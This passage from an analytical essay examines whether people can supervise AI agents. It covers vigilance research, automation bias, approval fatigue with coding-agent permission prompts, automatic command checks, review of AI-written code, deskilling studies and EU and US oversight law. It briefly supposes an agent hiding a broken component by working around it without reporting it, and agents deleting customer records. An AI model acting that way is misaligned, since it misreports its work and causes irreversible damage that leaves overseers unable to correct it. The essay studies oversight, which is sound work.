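Bainbridge supports her argument with earlier studies but doesn't test the whole claim, and some of the argument depends on the speed of the process. A programmer can often pause an agent and spend an hour reading what it did, whereas a pilot can't stop an aircraft in mid-air to work out what is wrong. The most worrying failures for the programmer are those that are complete before she notices them, such as the deletion of the customer records. Bainbridge also warns that automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it is beyond control. An agent could similarly hide a broken component by repeatedly working around it without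 reporting it.

### Whether experience removes complacency

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found complacency, meaning too little monitoring of an automated system, in both experts and novices. Simple practice did not overcome it, so companies cannot rely on practice to solve the problem. Automation bias also affected both groups, and the researchers concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. Working in a team did not remove it either.

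Experience still helps. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, more experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions, though the suggestions still misled them sometimes.

Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for people's attention. A programmer rarely just watches an agent, because she uses it to free herself for something else. She might answer email or, like the engineer at Anthropic, run three or four agents at once. Moving her attention to the work that needs it most is often sensible, so it is hard to say when she becomes complacent. If the agent fails once a month, checking it every few seconds would waste her time, but she may check less and less often the longer it runs without a failure.

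### How agents make supervision harder

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this older research to AI agents. Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society. They argue that developers and regulators rely on human oversight without asking whether anyone can provide it.

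An AI agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and messages to other programs faster than a person can read them. To judge one step, the user may need to remember what the agent did twenty steps earlier and what comes next in its plan. She does this alongside her own work, because she is both the agent's user and its overseer.

Agents ask for permission again and again, and users who keep approving these requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues, following others, call this approval fatigue. As the agent does more, users also lose situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening around them and what it means. For example, a programmer who wrote a function herself knows why it handles empty files in an odd way, but if the agent wrote it while she was in a meeting, she may not know that it handles them at all.

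From this, Mitchell and colleagues draw their central claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent wears down the attention, judgement and skill needed to supervise it. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems, so if tired users approve whatever sounds confident, developers may end up training agents to sound confident, which would make oversight harder still.

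The paper argues for a position and reviews other people's research, but reports no new experiment. It gives strong evidence that agents produce more than people can follow and that people monitor automation poorly. Its central claim goes further, and much of the support for it comes from studies of people who used AI to write essays or answer questions, and from developers' accounts of their own boredom. A direct test would measure how well people catch an agent's errors, have some of them supervise agents for several months, and then measure everyone again. Mitchell and colleagues cite no such test, and they call the feedback loop "potential".

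The claim also combines temporary and lasting harm, which need different evidence. A tired watcher may recover after a break, as Mackworth's subjects did. But a programmer who can no longer read code because an agent has written it all for two years has lost a skill that a break won't restore. The experiments on watching support only the claim of temporary harm, and the claim of lasting harm depends on the separate studies of skill loss.

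Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The difference between judging a page and authorising an action shows that adapting will be harder, but not that it's impossible.

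Another objection is that better explanations and records of the agent's actions will solve the problem. Those who doubt that a person can keep watch partly agree, but reply that someone has to read the explanations, and that no screen design can make up for a shift that is too long or a job that the user doesn't understand. Explanations produced poor results in the experiments on checking, which supports this reply.

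The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers learn to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this, and that failures are unavoidable in systems flexible enough to serve many different people. They add that training on users' ratings can't fix the problem if those users are inattentive. This is a good answer to someone who expects perfect agents, but a weaker one to someone who says only that an automatic check would catch more errors than a tired person does. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automatic checks as a supplement.

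### What people do at work

Records of how people use coding agents show some of the habits that worry Mitchell and colleagues. Claude Code users approve nearly all the permission prompts they see. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete files, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off.

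But users who stop approving each step may still be supervising. The Decoder, describing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. According to Blockchain News, the share passes 40% among people with about 750 sessions. These experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned to let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong, which would be closer to epistemic vigilance than to neglect. Or they may give it harder jobs, in which more goes wrong. People who stay for 750 sessions also probably differed from other new users at the start.

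An interruption shows only that the user noticed something, so these figures don't measure how many errors users missed. A programmer who interrupts the agent ten times because she dislikes its style could still miss a command that deletes a database.

Software teams can also catch errors later, when colleagues review a pull request (a proposed change to the code). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study period, the company's labels attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

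| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | Early-2025 level | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | Early-2025 level | 1.5 times as many |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The load on each reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Since the total number of pull requests had tripled, these percentages imply that people commented on about two-thirds more of them than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold.

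Reviewers had too many pull requests to review, but they do not seem to have treated AI-written code more carelessly than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get through review.

The company's measures of quality did not get worse. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. That counts against the view that less human review must soon lead to more failures. The researchers warn that these measures would miss many defects, including code that works today but is hard to maintain. The company also gave its staff unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so other companies may not do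 as well.

Public projects show a similar decline among the people who use agents most. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research code from 224 organisations. For people running fleets of agents, the share of pull requests that another person formally reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. AI-assisted pull requests in general were also less likely to get a review, typically by 8 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor had submitted. The gap may therefore reflect a few very productive people more than how reviewers treat AI code.

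### Asking less often

The simplest remedy is to ask for the user's attention less often and at better moments. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that agents should finish a sensible unit of work before presenting it, and stop for approval only before actions with serious consequences. Users already object to a far larger share of Claude Code's plans than of its individual requests.

Asking the user for approval less often can also make errors a larger share of what she reviews. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, 10 of them dangerous. An automatic filter lets 900 harmless commands run and, by mistake, one dangerous one. The programmer sees the remaining 99, nine of which are dangerous. Dangerous commands now make up one in 11 of her prompts instead of one in 100, so she has about a tenth as much to read and more reason to pay attention. Nobody checks the dangerous command that the filter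 missed, but she might well have missed it too if she had reviewed all 1,000.

If the filter instead blocks dangerous commands and the programmer reviews what it allows, her job becomes harder. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 that it allowed. Using both would have stopped 943, so in this experiment human review added almost nothing to the automatic check. The testers refused about three times as large a share of the commands that the check had blocked, although this comparison is rough because they refused only six of those it allowed.

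### Rotation and practice

Vigilance experiments provide good support for breaks. In one that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend moving people between tasks and sharing long jobs among several overseers. This keeps them fresher, but each newcomer has to learn what the agent has been doing, which is why Bainbridge's operators came in early. If a company rotated its programmers every half hour, they might be alert but not understand the work they were supervising. Rotation probably works best for tasks in which each decision doesn't depend on earlier ones, such as screening bags.

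Practice without the system addresses the other half of Bainbridge's problem. She suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. Mitchell and colleagues similarly want overseers to do the underlying work regularly without AI. Such practice could keep a programmer able to repair what an agent breaks, but it won't make her notice that something is broken. A simulator also can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of a response to each known fault.

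### Planted errors

Airports use a more direct method to keep screeners attentive. Software inserts fake images of guns and explosives into the X-rays of real bags and notifies screeners immediately when they spot one. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output in the same way. A user who missed several could take a break or get more training.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also make people better at finding real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and a T appeared in 10% of 250 displays. Half the students had one session with 50 extra displays scattered among the others, each containing a T and followed by feedback. They found more of the real Ts in that session than in one without extra displays, and false alarms stayed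 below 2.2%. The other students saw their extra displays in a single batch, in which half the displays contained a T, and benefited about as much.

This is encouraging because many other remedies have failed to remove the effect. Becker and colleagues list several, including showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at and making them wait before answering. A forced pause before a permission prompt may therefore do little to help people catch rare errors.

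However, the benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, planting one letter mostly helped them find that letter. Eye tracking suggested that people looked towards things that resembled the planted target rather than searching more of each display. A company can only plant failures it has imagined, so if it planted dangerous deletions, its programmers might get better at noticing deletions but no better at noticing that an agent was sending private data to an outside server.

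Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often artificially, because the operator would stop trusting it. Telling the user straight away that an error was a test, as the airport software does, may avoid this. But Becker and colleagues concluded that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, so the method may depend on some distortion of the user's beliefs. If the programmer comes to think the agent is worse than it is, she may refuse more of its good commands. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses but increased false alarms.

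Planted errors may also work no better than adding a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted errors did not improve detection compared with having two people read each scan, although a second reader costs much more than a test image.

### Alerts

An alert lets the user do something else until she has to step in, much as driver-monitoring systems warn a driver who looks away from the road. Bainbridge thought alarms were essential whenever someone had to notice a rare event quickly. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously rather than decline too gradually for anyone to notice.

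Alerts lose their value if there are too many, and Bainbridge warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse operators. Anthropic's automatic check normally blocks a risky action and lets the agent look for another way. It goes back to asking the user for approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so a request for approval means something unusual is happening. But the check can't alert the user to a danger it doesn't detect. As with the physicians' traffic lights, someone has to test how often it misses one.

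### The better the system, the less there is to watch for

Suppose a programmer answers 200 permission prompts a day from an AI agent. If one command in 100 is harmful, she sees two a day and has good reason to keep reading. If a better agent issues one harmful command in 10,000, she sees one about every ten working weeks. She will probably pay less attention with the better agent and be at least as likely to miss a harmful command.

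Far fewer harmful commands are likely to get past her with the better agent, so it seems wrong that she should then trust it less, as the strict reading of the attention condition implies. In the baggage experiment, targets became fifty times rarer and people were four times as likely to miss each one, so they missed about one-twelfth as many.

A defender of the condition could reply that the programmer doesn't need to watch every command, as long as she responds to a clear alert. She could meet that condition, but meeting it would depend as much on the quality of the alerts as on her. Or the defender could ask the company to monitor the agent instead, by regularly testing it on cases with known answers. Testers who plant errors know there is something to find, so they don't have to wait ten weeks for an error to appear.

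The defender's best reply may be that people use a better system differently. Because the new agent makes so few mistakes, the programmer may let it work directly on the customer records, which she never let the old one touch. If each missed failure then does more than twelve times as much damage, the total damage rises even though she misses only one-twelfth as many failures.

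## Does uncritical use weaken the ability to check?

The programmer who approved the bad command was tired, but she still knew how to read a file path. After two years of leaving the code to an agent, she might not know how to read one even when well rested.

If relying on an AI system makes people worse at checking it, their reliance weakens the ability that justified their trust, and the attention condition becomes much harder to satisfy. The programmer could meet the condition in her first year with the agent and fail it in her third without changing how she works. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar claim about people who oversee agents, as Bainbridge did about plant operators. To test it, researchers have to measure what people can do after the AI is taken away.

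### Less effort, less learning and lost skill

News coverage tends to merge three effects: reduced effort, missed learning and deskilling. A programmer who asks an AI agent to find a bug she could have found herself makes less effort, but she loses no skill as long as she could still find the next one. A new graduate on her team may use the agent to build a feature with an unfamiliar software library and finish without learning how the library works. He has learned less of a new skill but hasn't lost an existing one. The programmer would be deskilled if, after two years of using the agent, she could no longer find bugs she once found easily.

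Telling people to try harder helps only if the problem is a lack of effort. The graduate needs teaching, and a deskilled programmer needs practice. The three effects also need different evidence. An hour-long laboratory study can show that people learned less, but showing deskilling would take a comparison over months, which Mitchell and colleagues' claim lacks. Such a comparison is expensive, which may be one reason there is so little evidence of deskilling.

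### Taking the AI away

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested nearly a thousand high-school students in mathematics. PsyPost reports that the students came from about fifty classrooms at one large school in Turkey, and that the experiment ran for four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. Some students practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which had the same model but added instructions designed to protect learning. A control group had no AI.

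Students using GPT Base scored 48% higher on practice problems than the control group, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. After losing access to the AI, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed this harm, but that is a modest result given how much the tool had raised practice scores.

Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice. Some of the harm could also have come from the model's mistakes, which Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, mentions as another risk to learning. It also reports that students who used AI, including high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned. This is a problem for the idea that trust should depend on attention, because people who don't know they have learned less have no reason to trust the AI less.

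The effect can appear within 15 minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of them had an assistant based on GPT-5. The researchers had already given the assistant the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right.

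| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, never had AI | Solved, after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, after losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first experiment had a flaw. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass by copying from the AI. The AI group therefore probably kept more weak participants than the control group did. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues instead used a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The 6-point gap is the better estimate for fractions.

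In each experiment, skipped problems account for about half of the gap between the groups, and wrong answers account for the rest. The gap is unlikely to be due to deskilling, because people rarely forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. The people with AI had missed out on a dozen problems' worth of practice, and some of them were less willing to try once the AI was gone. Skipping problems may also have been a sensible response when the experiment became more tedious and nothing was at stake. A bookkeeper whose software failed on payday would have more reason to persist.

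Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking away the AI, so they can't say whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. A randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) provides some evidence that reduced learning can last. According to *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), undergraduates who had studied with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did substantially worse on tests several weeks later.

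### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the graduate's situation. The participants were 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

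The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which is about 15% of the total, although the paper gives it as 17%. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster on average, because some participants spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was largest on the questions about debugging, which Shen and Tamkin chose as one of the skills people need to supervise AI-written code. They think the group without AI learned to debug by making mistakes, since its typical participant ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. The comparison between question types was exploratory, and 52 people are too few to make it precise. But if this result holds up, using AI may interfere most with learning a skill that people need to check its work.

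The study measured learning over one hour, and the participants earned a flat fee for finishing as fast as they could. They had less reason to understand Trio than someone who would use it at work for the next year. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents leave less for the programmer to do. That seems likely, but they did not test it. Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen did the research on a programme the company runs, so a commercial bias would presumably have pushed the result in AI's favour.

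People also find it hard to stay away from AI when asked. In an early pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, after stronger warnings, about a quarter still did. Shen and Tamkin eventually used screen recordings to make sure the control group complied.

The best supported of the three effects is that people using AI learn less of a new skill. Randomised experiments have found this in schoolchildren, undergraduates and working programmers, with different tasks and AI models. These experiments don't show that experienced people lose what they already know.

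### Endoscopists without the software

The main evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of patients in whom she finds at least one adenoma. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* explains that a higher rate reduces patients' risk of later bowel cancer and of dying from it.

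Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI at four Polish centres. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced AI. In the three months afterwards, when they were using AI for some patients, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 they examined without it (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found them in about 184. The fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

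The comparison can't show that AI caused the fall, because other things may have changed in the same months. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that the study ran from September 2021 to March 2022, so it compares autumn with winter, during a pandemic. Different patients may have come in, or the clinics may have been more rushed. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, such as age. HMP Global Learning Network reports that people aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma. It also reports that exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after adjustment, but the researchers couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't recorded.

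A comparison group would have helped show how much of the fall was due to AI. If the rate at four similar centres that never introduced AI had fallen from 28% to 24% over the same winter, AI could explain only about 2 of the 6 points in Poland. If the rate in those centres had stayed at 28%, the case against AI would be much stronger. Better still, researchers could decide at random which doctors got the software first.

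Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Reiss writes that doctors could lose the skills the software is meant to support, but Budzyń and colleagues concluded more cautiously that there may be "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour". A doctor who has got used to a program that marks suspicious spots may look less carefully on days without it, and a reminder or some feedback might restore her old detection rate within a week. Three months is a short time for an experienced specialist to forget what an adenoma looks like, so reduced effort seems at least as plausible an explanation as deskilling.

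Other studies of colonoscopy are more encouraging. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study a reassuring signal. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even conclude that trainees who learned with AI did better colonoscopies later. They used existing records and studied only six endoscopists, so this is weaker evidence than the Polish study. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviewed the research on AI in clinical reasoning and found direct evidence of deskilling only in the study by Budzyń and colleagues, which is not enough to support a claim that whole professions are losing their skills.

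### Brain scans and surveys

Much of the public worry about AI and thinking comes from *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 preprint by Kosmyna and colleagues. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays, using electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals through the scalp. Eighteen people wrote with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with neither, in three sessions each. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. In a fourth session, 18 participants swapped conditions, and those who went from ChatGPT to writing unaided didn't fully catch up with the people who had written unaided from the start. They called this effect "cognitive debt".

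Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue that the data from Kosmyna and colleagues can't support such strong conclusions. They calculate that a study with this design needs about 159 participants. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes. Some of these tests will look significant by chance, and the preprint doesn't clearly explain how they corrected for that. It is also inconsistent about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

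Even reliable measurements would be hard to interpret. Stanković and colleagues point out that weaker connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation, and that people who used the search engine could quote their essays just as well as people who used no tool. If handing work to a tool always built up a debt, the search engine users should have shown signs of it too. It's also unsurprising that people struggle to quote sentences they didn't write. At most, the experiment suggests that people put less effort into an essay while ChatGPT writes much of it.

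Surveys cover more people but are weaker evidence of cause and effect. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, summarises Gerlich's study of 666 people. Those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking, especially younger participants, and cognitive offloading statistically accounted for the link. But people who dislike thinking hard may use AI more, which would produce the same correlation even if AI had no effect on them.

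Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who trusted AI more used it more, and those who used it more reported less reflection, less critical thinking and less need to understand things. The link with reflection was the strongest, at −0.66 on a scale where −1 would be a perfect negative relationship. Previous experience with AI didn't protect students from this pattern.

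Choudhuri and colleagues propose a "cognitive debt cycle", in which routine use weakens students' habits of thought and the weaker habits lead to more use. Their survey can't show this because each student answered it only once, and they acknowledge that they found associations rather than causes. The students also rated their own thinking, and their answers about trust and reflection were so closely related that the two scales nearly failed the researchers' own test for measuring separate things.

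*PAUSE* also describes an analysis that uses records of students' work rather than self-report, covering 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems it could answer, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they had retained. Like the Polish study, this analysis compares periods before and after AI, and schooling changed in other ways during those ten years. But its results are consistent with those of the randomised experiments, and it is far larger.

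### Can reliance undermine itself?

The argument that reliance on AI undermines the checking it depends on has two steps: relying on AI makes people worse at checking, and being worse at checking makes them rely on it more. There is good evidence for the first step among people who are still learning a skill, but little among people who have already learned it. There is less evidence for the second step. Shen and Tamkin cite an observational study in which students who were weaker at coding were more likely to ask an AI for help. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working unaided starts to feel harder, but they did not test this. Nobody seems to have followed the same people through both steps.

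Losing skill also doesn't have to lead to worse results, because a better agent can make up for it, just as it can make up for less attention. Suppose the programmer catches 70% of defects in her first year and 40% in her third, while the agent goes from introducing 5 defects per 100 changes to 2. The number that get through then falls from 1.5 to 1.2 per 100 changes.

If trust should depend on reliability, a programmer whose own coding is getting worse has more reason to rely on an AI agent. But she should trust it less if trust should depend on her ability to stay attentive and critical, because she can check less of what it does. If she then wrote the code herself, it might well be worse than the agent's.

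A defender of the condition would presumably answer that she should have kept doing enough unaided work to stay a competent checker. That is reasonable, but it adds to what the condition requires. Besides staying alert whenever she uses the agent, she has to spend part of her working week on tasks the agent could do faster, and her employer has to pay for that time.

A programmer can also become worse at checking without losing any general skill. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that the researcher Storey uses "cognitive debt" to mean the erosion of a team's shared understanding of the software it runs. If nobody on the programmer's team wrote the part of their company's billing system that rounds some invoices down, she may not know why it does that, and a test of her coding skill wouldn't reveal the gap.

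### Using AI without losing the skill

The strongest evidence about how to protect learning comes from studies that controlled what kind of help people got. Bastani and colleagues largely removed the harm by changing the tutor's instructions. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to get hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors or no help with mathematics problems. People who got ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those who got no help, and their gains did not differ significantly from those of people who got the tutors' hints. AI help can therefore improve learning, at least when it comes as prepared hints rather than from a chatbot that does whatever the student asks.

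Most adults use an assistant that will simply give them the answer, so they have to set their own limits. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers who had AI and grouped them by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
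| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who repeatedly asked the AI whether their code was right scored lowest, even though they spent the longest on the tasks. They relied on the AI to check their code as well as write it. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made little difference to scores.

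These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the ones who asked for explanations may already have been more curious. The same problem affects a similar result from Liu and colleagues. In their second experiment, people who said they had used the AI for hints solved 76% of the later problems, about the same as the control group, while those who had used it for answers solved 65%. The groups had done about equally well on the test at the start, but that test had only three easy fraction problems, so it couldn't measure much of the difference between people.

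Trying the task before using AI may also help. Choudhuri and colleagues describe an earlier study in which software engineering students benefited from AI when they used it to get unstuck after working on their own, but ran into trouble when they turned to it before they understood the basics. This fits the idea that people learn from struggling with a problem. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who struggled more also learned more.

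Protecting the skill takes time, though. The programmers without AI took about 23 minutes on average. Those who had the AI write everything saved three or four minutes, while those who asked for explanations saved no time. A graduate with a deadline may reasonably conclude that he can use AI to save time or to learn, but not both on the same task. For this reason, Liu and colleagues doubt that relying on users' restraint will work, and call measures such as limits on use "band-aids". They would prefer developers to build systems that sometimes withhold help.

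These studies all concern people who are learning, and none tested how an experienced programmer or endoscopist can keep a skill while using AI every day. Bainbridge recommends regular unaided practice, as do Mitchell and colleagues, but how much a person would need is unknown.

### Skills people can afford to lose

Few people mind being slow at long division, because calculators do it better and losing the skill leaves time for something more useful. Shen and Tamkin make a similar point about accounting software, which freed accountants from raw calculation to work on bookkeeping and tax strategy. They also left code writing out of their quiz, partly because remembering exact syntax matters less when an AI can supply it. A programmer who forgets the order of a function's inputs, for example, has probably lost nothing important.

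Liu and colleagues reply that even a skill people can hand to a calculator may be a step towards learning others. A child who never understands fractions will struggle with algebra, whatever tools she has. This is a good reason to protect learning in schools, but a weaker one for protecting a skill in an adult who learned algebra twenty years ago and no longer needs fractions.

Even with a calculator, giving up checking is riskier than giving up calculation. A shopkeeper who orders 48 boxes at $21 each doesn't need to work out for herself that they cost $1,008. But she should know that the answer is about $1,000, so that if she sees $10,080 on the screen, she realises she has typed an extra zero. Relying on the calculator is safe partly because she can still estimate, which is enough to catch the worst mistakes, and partly because calculators almost never make mistakes of their own.

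How much skill a person needs to check work depends on the task. A bookkeeper who sees two invoices side by side can spot a duplicate without knowing how to find one in the accounts. In programming, the skill needed to check seems much closer to the skill needed to do the work, since the advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed far more of the hidden defects than the beginners did. Shen and Tamkin's quiz didn't directly test whether people who learned to program with AI are worse at catching an AI's errors than people who learned without it.

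The endoscopist's case is similar. It matters that she finds fewer adenomas unaided, even if the software is always running, because she uses the same skill to find the ones it misses. If she loses that skill, she can no longer add anything to the software's results, and the clinic won't notice unless someone tests her with it switched off.

A user can still give up checking if someone else does it. A shopkeeper doesn't test her calculator because its manufacturer already did. A company could let most of its programmers delegate freely to AI and keep a few experts to review the work. But those experts would need years of practice, which today's experts got as juniors by writing and debugging code themselves. A company that lets all its new graduates delegate everything can rely on its senior programmers for a while but may have trouble replacing them.

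## Do laws make the use of AI depend on an attentive person?

A company can usually decide who checks its AI's work, but in some fields the law governs this. Rules that rely on a person to catch the system's errors apply to recruitment firms that rank applicants with AI, hospitals that use software to suggest treatments, drivers who let their cars steer themselves, and barristers who look for precedents with a chatbot. The rules differ in how much they require of that person.

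| Rule | Who has the duty | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Supplier of a high-risk system | A system that people are able to check |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisation using the system | A named person with the competence and authority to check |
| US exemption for clinical decision software | Software developer | Software that a professional is able to check |
| Rules for cars the driver must supervise | Driver | Actual attention |
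| Rules for cars that need no constant supervision | Driver | Readiness to take over |
| English lawyers' duty to verify | Lawyer | Actual checking |

### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act classifies tools that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider (the company that supplies such a system) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. This requirement doesn't oblige anyone to check the system's output, so if a recruiter could overrule the rankings but has accepted every one for six months, that alone does not put the provider in breach.

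The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. A warning on the screen might satisfy this requirement, although Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that awareness gives little protection. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a recruiter's employer, not the provider, controls how many applications she has to read in a day.

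Article 14 does require people to check the results of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But this does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Two people may still make the same mistake if both start from the system's match.

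Under *Article 26* of the Act, in the European Commission's text, organisations that use high-risk systems ("deployers") must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That covers much of what Sterz and colleagues think an overseer needs, but it doesn't mention time or rest, unless these count as "support". Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the logs record how long each decision took, they could show that a recruiter spent only two seconds on each of the 4,000 rankings they accepted.

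The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume this satisfies Article 26. The article requires more, but an inspector can confirm that a name is on a chart far more easily than that the person can do the job.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.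 A private firm that starts using a ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without these duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty that covers more than high-risk systems. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to help them develop that understanding. One of the EU's reasons was the burden on small companies.

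### Clinical software that a doctor can check

In the US, a similar idea determines whether some medical software is regulated as a medical device. In December 2016, Congress excluded certain software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device, according to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Software qualifies only if its developer intends it to let a health professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

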